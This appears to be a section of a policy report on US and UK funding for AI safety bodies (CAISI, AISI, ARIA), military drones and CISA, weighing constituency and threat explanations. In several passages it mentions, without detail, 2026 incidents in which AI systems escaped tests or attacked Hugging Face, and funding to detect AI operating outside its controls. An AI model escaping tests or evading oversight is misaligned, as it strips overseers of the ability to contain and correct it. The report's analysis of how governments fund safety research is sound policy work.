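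The lack of a jump is only weak evidence against the threat view. Less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, and Congress took more than seven months to fund the response to Zika, a far more familiar danger. The AI incidents also hadn't killed anyone. The request to nearly triple CAISI's budget shows that officials already wanted more testing before there was any public scare. The threats they had in mind seem to have been China and people who misuse AI.

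The government's treatment of CAISI in the meantime is more telling, because it did not require Congress. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST had proposed to judge the budget increase by the number of published reports on frontier models. The targets were eight in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five.

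Former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Such interference would be a form of capture, which a larger budget would not prevent.

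The White House may take the danger seriously and now get the test results privately. But a badly frightened government would probably have found CAISI a permanent director. Its other responses, including the voluntary agreement and a report from the president's science advisers, also cost very little. Fear seems to have led to attention more readily than to money or administrative effort.

The request for 2028, which the president should send to Congress in February 2027, will be a clearer test because it will be the first that officials have finished since the incidents. IFP wants it to include the full $84 million. If the White House requests close to that amount while CAISI still has few contractors, the threat view will look considerably stronger. A request that stays near $27 million would suggest that the escapes had little effect, at least on the budget office.

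### Research grants from NSF and DARPA

CAISI mostly tests existing models. Agencies that pay universities and companies to do science would normally fund research on making future models controllable. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the largest federal funder of university research in computing. Congress funds it through six accounts, for research, education, large equipment, running costs, its governing board and its inspector general. No account is specifically for AI safety, so any total for alignment research depends on which programmes and grants one counts.

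The clearest case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that NSF started in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and its partner Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million over two years, and the first round of grants came to $10.9 million. Some of the proposals they invited were for inspecting the internal workings of AI models to find unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, which is alignment research by most definitions. But the programme also covered the everyday reliability of learning systems such as robots, so only part of the money counts as alignment funding.

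The programme's budget was about $10 million a year, as large as CAISI's appropriation. Its origin doesn't fit the constituency view very well, because the outside partner was a donor with nothing to sell. In Kingdon's terms, Open Philanthropy was a policy entrepreneur. Its role also complicates the claim that private funding replaces public funding, since its money helped to start a government programme.

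NSF also pays for research on explaining AI systems' decisions, proving that software meets its specification and keeping models accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Whether this is alignment work depends on the project. A proof that a drone's software never exceeds a speed limit helps people control the drone, but does little to reveal the goals of a much more capable system. The number of NSF grants that count as alignment work could be very small or very large, depending on how broadly the term is defined.

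DARPA's programmes raise the same problem. In the late 2010s the agency began Explainable AI, to help people understand why a system reached a decision, and Assured Autonomy, to provide evidence that vehicles and other machines that learn are safe. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, dealt with enemies who feed a system misleading inputs, such as an altered image. The first two have some bearing on alignment, while the third is mainly about security, though its methods may also help with alignment.

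All three fit the exception to the rivalry argument, since an army needs dependable machines whether or not its officers worry about human extinction. But such research probably stops short of the harder problem of systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them, because a commander has little use for a theory of such systems.

The Action Plan came closer to that problem when it recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from CAISI and NSF. The plan is not binding, as IFP points out, and it could not provide money. But with a normal budget, the programme could quickly become the largest identifiable source of federal money for alignment research. IFP compares its $84 million for CAISI to the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project. The programme's money would come through the defence bill, where it would not have to compete with the FBI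 or NASA.

University researchers may have more at stake in NSF's overall budget than in any dedicated safety programme. For 2027 the White House wanted to cut that budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction about 300 times as large as the increase it proposed for CAISI. Very little of NSF's budget goes to alignment, but if the cuts fell evenly, a $10 million safety programme would lose about $5.5 million. Computing departments would also have less money to train doctoral students, whom the field is short of.

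The Senate Appropriations Committee would keep NSF at $8.8 billion. NSF funds universities across the country, which lobby, so it has much the same kind of local support as the manufacturing network. Alignment researchers at universities benefit from that support even if no member of Congress has heard of their work.

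## United States money for military AI and cybersecurity

The Pentagon wants to increase the budget of its drone unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 242-fold, from $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. The group took over from Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific.

That overstates how fast drone spending would grow, because the group's small 2026 budget left out most of the Pentagon's drones. The Pentagon requested more than $70 billion in total for drones and defences against them for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. A year earlier it had requested $16.5 billion. The categories may not match exactly, but the total request seems to have grown a little more than fourfold.

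### What the $54.6 billion would buy

Only $1 billion of the request was for the regular defence appropriation. The other $53.6 billion, or 98%, depended on a reconciliation bill. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
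| Buying drones for use in the air, at sea and on land | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying drone forces in contested areas | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones. The supply money would lease sites, pay for thousands of container platforms and hire commercial carriers to move them, so landlords and shipping firms would gain as well as drone makers. The counter-drone money would protect more than 250 sites, at up to $58 million each, so it would reach far more congressional districts than a drone factory does.

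Officials put the whole request under research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained that the group would develop new capabilities within weeks and would not typically buy large quantities of any one item. This appears to conflict with the department's own overview, which describes "mass procurement of small aerial drones".

The department also requested $46 billion through reconciliation for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, its programme for government-owned computing centres. Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion for this programme, but that is probably a single budget line. The department wanted another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. The Energy Department also favoured hardware. It requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at national laboratories and a $1.1 billion cut to its Office of Science, according to MeriTalk.

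Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the department was relying on reconciliation because it would give the department more time to commit the money, much of the money was for one-time increases, and drone technology was changing quickly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* called this approach a gamble because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November.

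### What Congress did with it

By the summer, three of the four committees that handle defence had written their bills. Each gave the group only the $1 billion in the regular request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reconciliation money goes in a separate bill, so the committees had not necessarily rejected it. But Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators already doubted in June that such a bill would pass.

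The Senate Appropriations Committee released its defence bill on 16 November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The bill would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request into the regular budget. The table compares four programmes, using figures from the Pentagon, the Congressional Research Service and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Golden Dome is Donald Trump's planned missile shield.

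| Programme | Requested through reconciliation ($ billion) | Moved to the regular budget ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts for munitions | 43.4 | 40.6 | 93% |
| Golden Dome | 17.5 | 9.4 | 54% |
| F-35 fighter | 12.3 | 5.7 | 46% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 53.6 | 3.0 | 6% |

The group's $3 billion seems to come on top of the $1 billion in the regular request. If so, the group would get $4 billion, nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. The committee also added $2 billion for a separate counter-drone task force. Counting that as part of the drone request would raise the group's share to only 9%. The committee spread both sums across the armed services, so the group might not control all the money listed under its name.

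These programmes competed with one another because a single committee divided a single sum among them, which is not true of drones and CAISI. The committee's total almost exactly matches the president's request for the accounts in its bill, so the nearly $92 billion it added for favoured purposes had to come from elsewhere in the bill. Paying for submarines and other ships in instalments freed some of that money.

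### Suppliers or readiness

Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 in Texas and has long advertised that the aircraft has suppliers in nearly every state. Most senators can therefore point to F-35 jobs in their states, whereas the drone group has existed only since 2025. If constituencies decide funding, the F-35 should have kept a much larger share of its money than the drones did.

The F-35 kept a share nearly eight times as large, but the details fit the jobs explanation less well. The committee added 25 of the 53 aircraft that the Pentagon had requested through reconciliation. With the 32 in the regular request, that would bring the total to 57, which is 28 fewer than the Pentagon wanted. A committee determined to protect F-35 jobs could have added all 53.

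The committee's stated reason was that the F-35 needs "recurring, annual investment". This is plausible, since a production line that makes aircraft every year can't easily depend on a one-time payment, but a supplier would also want the committee to give this reason.

The first argument for readiness is the size of the increase. Even tenfold growth in a year, which would be very fast, would have brought the group's funding to $2.3 billion, and the draft provides $4 billion. Pentagon officials had also said little about what the group had achieved. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its explanatory statement that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee also warned against multiyear contracts for programmes without a mature design or proven production.

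The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limiting the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered some overdue reports. The same clause would limit travel money for the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The committee may have picked these two targets because Hegseth valued them, rather than because it doubted the group.

Golden Dome fits neither explanation well. It is new, and parts of it, such as interceptors in space, remain unproven, yet it kept a larger share than the F-35. Established missile makers stand to gain from it, which may have helped, but its network of existing suppliers is far smaller than the F-35's. Munitions are easier to explain, because the war with Iran had depleted American stocks. Lockheed Martin makes many of the missiles as well as the F-35, so its lobbyists would have been content to see either funded.

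Committees also have their own interests. The armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, while the appropriations committees write the regular defence budget. Moving money into the regular budget therefore gave the appropriators more control over it. That helps explain why they moved $69 billion, but not why they favoured fighters over drones.

By the time the bill appeared, re-election can't have been much of a motive for its leading figures. Mitch McConnell, who introduced it, was retiring, and Susan Collins, who chaired the full committee, had lost her seat two weeks earlier. But staff had probably drafted much of the bill before the election, and other members still had voters to please.

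Readiness probably explains most of the group's small share. The F-35's suppliers may have helped it keep more, but nobody seems to have tested whether senators with more F-35 work in their states pushed harder for the aircraft.

### Better evidence for local interests

Other aircraft offer a clearer test, because Congress added money that the Pentagon had not requested by any route. The House Appropriations Committee proposed raising funding for Black Hawk helicopters from the $70 million the Pentagon wanted to $690 million, and for Chinooks from $330 million to $770 million. The Senate draft adds $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transport aircraft for the Air National Guard, which has units in every state. Neither fear of China nor the war in Ukraine easily explains why the Guard would need those aircraft more than the drone group needed money.

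Even so, the committees disagreed about the Army's aircraft budget. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reports that House appropriators wanted to raise it by 47%, while the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to cut it by 7%. The Pentagon had also said it was open to revisiting its helicopter cuts.

For 2026, Congress had similarly added $18.3 billion for weapons programmes beyond the Pentagon's request, with $14.4 billion for buying equipment and $3.9 billion for research and development, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). Those additions fit the prediction that money goes to things companies can sell in quantity. But Congress does not always favour hardware, since for 2027 the House appropriators proposed cutting purchases by $9.2 billion and adding $2.2 billion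 to research and development.

### Where the money stood in early December

The House committee approved its defence bill 34 to 27 in June, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The text of the Senate bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting where the committee amends and votes on a bill.

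Demarest and Novelly (2026), in *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*, said a reconciliation bill was very unlikely to pass in the remaining weeks of the old Congress and impossible after that. Republicans had been working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but mainly to replace munitions. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to $1.5 trillion (Beinart, 2026, in *Coons*).

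Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected another stopgap spending bill, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had asked Congress to attach extra money for defence and Golden Dome. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began preparing a package to combine a stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would add money for munitions but could block funds for offensive operations against Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

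The drone group will spend at about its 2026 rate of $225.9 million a year, 0.4% of what the Pentagon wanted, unless a deal makes an exception. F-35 production can continue under stopgap funding because the aircraft has a regular budget, but the 25 extra aircraft have to wait.

The constituency view does not easily explain why the $350 billion request collapsed, since nearly every large arms company stood to gain from the money. The Straits Times (2026), in *Trump's US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats*, reports that shares in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman fell after the election, which suggests that investors had expected the industry to get at least part of it. An unpopular war and a change of majority mattered more than the contractors' influence. This is close to Wilson's claim that presidents, rather than suppliers, decide the size of the defence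 budget, although here the voters overruled the president.

### Companies, commands and districts

The young companies with most to gain from military AI include Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, and Palantir, which sells software for analysing data and choosing targets. In *The Coming US Boost to Defense and Europe’s Response*, the consultancy Capstone names both as likely to benefit, along with the older contractor Leidos, though this is a forecast for clients rather than a record of contracts.

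Both companies were winning large contracts before the 2027 request. In March 2025 the Marine Corps gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $642 million for defences against drones. That August the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The government can buy much less than these maximums.

Palantir reported a little under $6 million of federal lobbying for 2024, compared with about $13 million for Lockheed Martin. But Lockheed's revenue was about 25 times as large, so Palantir spent roughly ten times as much on lobbying per dollar of revenue. Palantir may need to lobby more because it is a young company trying to change what the Pentagon buys. Its lobbying total also covers its business with other agencies, so nobody can say how much of it concerned weapons.

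Palantir was lobbying before the drone group existed, so the group's budget did not create this lobby, but earlier government contracts may have. Palantir has sold to intelligence agencies since its first years, and the CIA's venture capital fund was an early investor. Government money came well before the present lobby, as Pierson's account of policy feedback would predict.

New companies have done fairly well in Congress. The Senate draft provides $1.9 billion for what it calls "new entrant munitions", including Blackbeard, a low-cost hypersonic missile from the start-up Castelion. The House bill has $836 million for a similar purpose, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. If Congress had cut the drone request mainly out of loyalty to the old contractors, these companies should have struggled too. Unlike the drone group, they offered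 named weapons whose price and progress a committee could check.

Older contractors also gain from the move to drones. The Senate draft adds $220 million for Coyotes, small interceptors made by RTX (formerly Raytheon) that shoot down drones.

The main beneficiary inside the Pentagon may be a new command for autonomous warfare. Hegseth has announced the command, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a goal for it to begin operating by October 2027. Its officers would have careers, staff and a budget to defend, so they could become lasting supporters of drones within the Pentagon even if Congress never provides the $54.6 billion.

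Fewer congressional districts have jobs that depend on drones than on the F-35, but that is changing. Anduril chose a site near Columbus, Ohio, for a large weapons factory and promised 4,000 jobs. If the jobs come, Ohio's members of Congress will have a reason to defend drone purchases that they did not have when the Pentagon started buying drones.

### Money for reliable and controllable weapons

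The drone group's request for 2027 is about 2,000 times CAISI's $27 million. But most of the group's money would go to drones, interceptors, supplies and personnel. The $4.5 billion for software and controls is closer to research. Counting only that money cuts the ratio by a factor of 12, to about 167.

The gap for 2026 may be much smaller. If the group divided its $225.9 million in the same proportions, about $19 million went to software and controls, less than twice what CAISI received. The real figure is probably higher, because a group still testing prototypes needs software more than container platforms.

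Some of this software work is about control. The Pentagon wants "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives an aim and the drones work out how to achieve it. A drone that misinterprets the aim could attack the wrong target, so engineers have to check that it does what the operator meant. This is a limited, practical version of the alignment problem. If 5% of the $4.5 billion went to such checks, that would be $225 million, more than 20 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

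No public budget line shows whether the share spent on making AI reliable is 5% or close to zero. The Pentagon's plans for AI in the reconciliation request describe computing centres, drone software and the automation of intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance, but give no separate sum for reliability. DARPA's programmes on explaining and assuring machine-learning systems are closer to that purpose, but they are small beside the drone request. The Senate draft's $203 billion for Pentagon research and development doesn't help identify the share either, because basic and applied research have made up less than a tenth of such totals in recent years.

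The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also tests weapons, independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from about 94 to about 46 and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still do their own testing, and Hegseth argued that the office duplicated their work. But the Pentagon was then preparing to buy many more autonomous weapons, whose behaviour is harder to predict than a missile's.

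The constituency view explains this quite well. A contractor gains little from an independent test, which can delay or end a sale, while the soldiers who would benefit can't easily lobby. The threat view can explain it too, because an official who fears falling behind China may see testing as a delay. Cost explains it poorly, because the expected saving was tiny compared with the increase the Pentagon then requested for drones.

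### CISA, a small agency beside a large industry

The White House has twice proposed large cuts to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, whose budget is about $3 billion. The constituency view would predict strong support for government spending on cybersecurity, because the industry is so large. The research firm Gartner estimates that customers worldwide spend more than $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and American companies are among the largest sellers.

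For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $491 million, the first major cut since the agency's creation in 2018. Members of both parties preferred a cut of $134 million, which would have restored nearly three quarters of the money. But by April 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year appropriation for CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which was running on temporary measures while the parties argued about immigration enforcement. CISA still had no settled budget, despite support in both parties for a smaller cut.

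The White House published two figures for its proposed 2027 cut to CISA's budget, $707 million in the budget summary and around $360 million in the detailed appendix. The figures may be measured from different starting points, but MeriTalk could not find the reason for the difference. By then CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

The White House wrote that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". This is the most direct evidence that a grudge over CISA's election work led to the cuts, but the grudge can't easily explain their size. CISA had closed its misinformation offices by the spring of 2025, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told Congress that the agency was "back on mission". A second and possibly larger cut a year later therefore had to fall on other work. The White House also mentioned offices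 that duplicated state and federal programmes. Some duplication is likely in a field with so many agencies, though the budget summary did not identify the offices.

If the industry was silent about the $707 million cut to CISA, a simpler explanation is that vendors had little to lose. CISA's whole budget is about 1.5% of what the world spends on cybersecurity, and much of it pays CISA's own staff. The Pentagon, which wanted $11.3 billion for cyber activities in 2027, is a far more important customer. If half of the cut fell on contracts, vendors earned a 20% margin and a hundred of them shared the loss equally, each would lose about $700,000 a year in profit. A large vendor would be unlikely to risk a quarrel with the White House over that amount.

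Some vendors might gain from a smaller CISA. The agency scans the systems of utilities and local governments for weaknesses for free, and a town that lost this service might pay a vendor for it. Other vendors would lose, because CISA also buys commercial security tools for civilian agencies. If vendors had much influence over the cuts, those purchases would probably survive while free services and staff were cut. CISA's loss of staff fits this pattern, but some staff may have left because the president attacked the agency.

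CISA's other beneficiaries are hospitals, water companies, towns and their customers. They are numerous, each gains a little, and few would notice an attack that CISA prevented. In this respect they are more like the people who would benefit from research on loss of control than like defence contractors. A large industry in the same field therefore protects an agency only if the companies depend on that agency's budget, as Emergent depended on the stockpile's.

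The threat view does not easily explain the cuts either, because officials proposed them while warning about cyberattacks. One possible explanation is that the White House regards cyber defence as a job for the military and the states. Another is that officials prepared the 2027 request before the release of the AI models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

### New money against AI-enabled attacks

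Public money specifically for defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks was hard to find in 2026. The Pentagon asked for $500 million for a set of AI projects that includes support for cyber operations, which can mean attack as well as defence. The same money would also cover AI in intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance, and the request also depended on reconciliation. Some of CAISI's requested increase would pay for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. The largest new commitment seems to have been $1 billion in private money from OpenAI.

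Defence against drones did much better. The Senate committee added $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, an amount equal to about two thirds of CISA's whole budget. Officials had seen from Iran and Ukraine what drones can do, and companies had interceptors ready to sell, so both views predict the increase.

An increase elsewhere in the 2027 request is harder to attribute to suppliers. The White House wanted to nearly double the budget of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, from $235 million to $450 million. The money would pay for agents who investigate the theft of American technology and for inquiries into semiconductor imports. Few contractors would profit from that, although American chip makers might welcome protection from foreign rivals. The White House was evidently willing to pay for government staff when their work suited its priorities.

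## Britain and other governments that fund alignment research

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models much as CAISI does, and also pays for research. Its basic budget for the year from April 2026 is £60 million, or about $80 million. That is eight times what Congress gave CAISI, though the British economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The budget is also close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs for all the tasks the White House has set it.

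Britain is the strongest counterexample to the constituency view. No contractor depends on AISI as Emergent depended on the stockpile, and no town would lose a factory if AISI closed, so on that view AISI should be tiny. Part of its money goes to testing for misuse, but even if only a quarter went to work on loss of control, that would be about $20 million a year, twice CAISI's whole appropriation.

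### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, at first mostly to help Britain build and adopt them. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He hired researchers to test models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

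Only a few people were pressing for this, including Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and two government advisers, Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board. Those pressing for it fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs well, since they redirected money that the government had promised for another purpose. According to Eastern Eye, critics thought the institute might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work.

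Within weeks of taking office in July 2024, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It kept the institute, which the Conservatives had founded. The constituency view implies the opposite choice, because a university and a city backed the supercomputer. But the institute was much cheaper to keep, and less than a year later the government promised Edinburgh up to £750 million for a supercomputer.

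### A flat budget until the incidents of 2026

Labour kept the institute without expanding it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). Over the same period, the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, would grow by 13%. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. That £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies.

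The budget of Britain's safety institute was shrinking in real terms before AI systems began to escape from tests. By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

The October 2026 Budget came three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million. If the government spreads that over the three remaining years of the settlement, AISI's total budget will be £100 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's current appropriation. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) also reports £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Few other governments, if any, appear to have a budget line specifically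 for that danger.

Britain's new funding is the best evidence so far for the threat view. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and other official statements changed at about the same time. In February a member of Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. The AI minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research but named no emergency plan. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

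Fear was probably not the only cause. Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey, and new ministers like to announce new programmes. Most of the new security money also went to biosecurity (£165 million) and cyber defence (£154 million). AISI and the new unit, the two bodies that deal with loss of control, got a third of the £479 million total. The £500 million in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) may be roughly this total, rounded up. Larger totals in the press include other items, such as investment in British technology firms.

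The remaining two thirds fits the constituency view more easily. The cyber money includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the government is putting in. But biological and cyber threats are more familiar than runaway AI, so officials might have divided the money this way without any lobbying.

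AISI can affect how large the danger looks to ministers, as the US Air Force could in the late 1950s. On 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. De Zoete is the adviser who helped Sunak in 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The warning seems accurate, and many researchers outside government would agree with it. Still, an agency that receives money to study a danger has an interest in reporting it. The letter came too late to influence the October Budget, but AISI had been briefing ministers for years.

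### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme for alignment began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* offered researchers up to £1 million each, plus cloud computing and the chance of investment for start-ups. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that count, which is much narrower than Coefficient's own total for AI safety, the British fund was larger than a year of Coefficient's grants.

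By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Not all of the £27 million was British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was nearly half of the fund's growth since its launch, and it leaves about £21 million from other sources. If the total includes the computing credits Amazon offered, worth up to £5 million, about £16 million remains. That remainder also includes money from Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies, as well as public money from Canada and Australia, so the British taxpayer's share could be well below £16 million.

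AISI reportedly received more than 800 applications, so it funded about one in 13. The NIH has typically funded about one in five. At the NIH's rate, AISI would have made about 160 grants. At the average of £450,000 each, these would have cost about £72 million, more than AISI's budget for the year.

This counts against the argument about readiness but doesn't refute it, because writing an application takes much less work than carrying out the project. Some applicants probably worked on neighbouring subjects and relabelled their proposals to suit a new fund, and others may have had offers from philanthropies. Knowing how many proposals the reviewers thought good enough but could not afford would settle the matter. If that was only a tenth of the 740 or so they rejected, funding them would have cost another £33 million and more than doubled the programme.

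In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* now lists a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The reason might be a lack of senior people to choose and supervise the projects, as a lack of applicants can't easily explain the change. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project started, now runs Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient. That equals two years of AISI's basic budget, so private donors can compete with a government for the people it needs to spend its money well.

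The grants may also create less of a British constituency than one might expect from their number, because researchers in other countries can praise AISI but can't vote for the ministers who fund it. If Pierson is right about policy feedback, spreading 60 grants over eight countries probably hurt the programme's political future, even though it was probably good for the science.

### From Safety to Security

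In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also gave it a team on criminal misuse, and his department said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted this as a turn towards defence, because the UK institute was also forming a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Hogarth disagreed, telling Sims, who was writing for a security trade magazine, that the UK institute had focused on security from the start.

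The grants since then support Hogarth's view more than his critics'. In 2025 the renamed institute set up a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project launched with three times as much money and offered grants five times as large. In October 2025 a government minister still included risks from autonomous systems in the institute's remit (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

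The new name did not bring in more money either. The institute got £66 million for the year after the change and less for the years that followed. The word "security" may have protected it from a larger cut, as the Copenhagen School would expect, but nobody can observe what it would have received under a different name.

### Why Britain paid

Companies that might have objected to Britain's funding of alignment research helped to pay for it. This weakens the explanation that perhaps nobody powerful objected because Britain has fewer companies building frontier models than the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. American AI companies had also urged Congress in 2024 to put CAISI's predecessor into law, so industry opposition can't easily explain why CAISI stayed small.

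The companies might have behaved differently if AISI could give them orders, but it tests their models by agreement. In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Those inspectors, however, had a legal right to enter the mills. Labour promised in 2024 to make binding rules for the most powerful AI models but has not yet done so. Research grants and voluntary tests are the part of AI safety with few natural opponents, as in Wilson's table.

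Britain's form of government helped more. Sunak could create a taskforce without persuading a subcommittee, and Healey could add £120 million without asking another party for votes. A prime minister can also claim credit more credibly than one of 535 members of Congress. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham, the prime minister and a former mayor of Greater Manchester, wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. A strong executive makes it easier to act on a priority, but doesn't determine what the priority is. Canada and Japan also have parliamentary governments, but neither has funded a safety institute on this scale.

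Ministers also had an economic argument. When the Alignment Project began, they called mistrust one of the largest barriers to the use of AI and said alignment research would remove it. The announcement of OpenAI's contribution mentions productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs. The constituency view predicts such appeals to technology firms and the health service. But unlike NIST's budget papers, the British announcements also said plainly that powerful AI models might become difficult to control. By November 2026, Burnham was making that the main argument. In the Prime Minister's Office's account of his evidence to Parliament, the risk of AI improving itself without human direction comes well before any mention of jobs.

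The most plausible account is that a few determined people got the institute started, a strong executive made that easy, and the government then raised the institute's budget because of the incidents of 2026. The £60 million may well be too little for anyone to fight over, since it is about 0.4% of what the science department spends on research and development each year. A believer in the constituency view could point to this, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two countries, because CAISI's $10 million is even less.

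### ARIA and the rest of British research

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British counterpart of DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. The programme tries to get mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers write a model of the part of the world the system will act in, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. The system must then supply a proof that its actions will keep the risk of those outcomes below a set limit, and a simpler program checks the proof. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world, which is a serious limitation for systems that deal with people rather than physical infrastructure.

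If ARIA spreads the £59 million over four years, it will spend nearly £15 million a year, about twice CAISI's appropriation. ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose what to fund, so the programme exists largely because one researcher, David Dalrymple, proposed it, even though no industry was asking for it.

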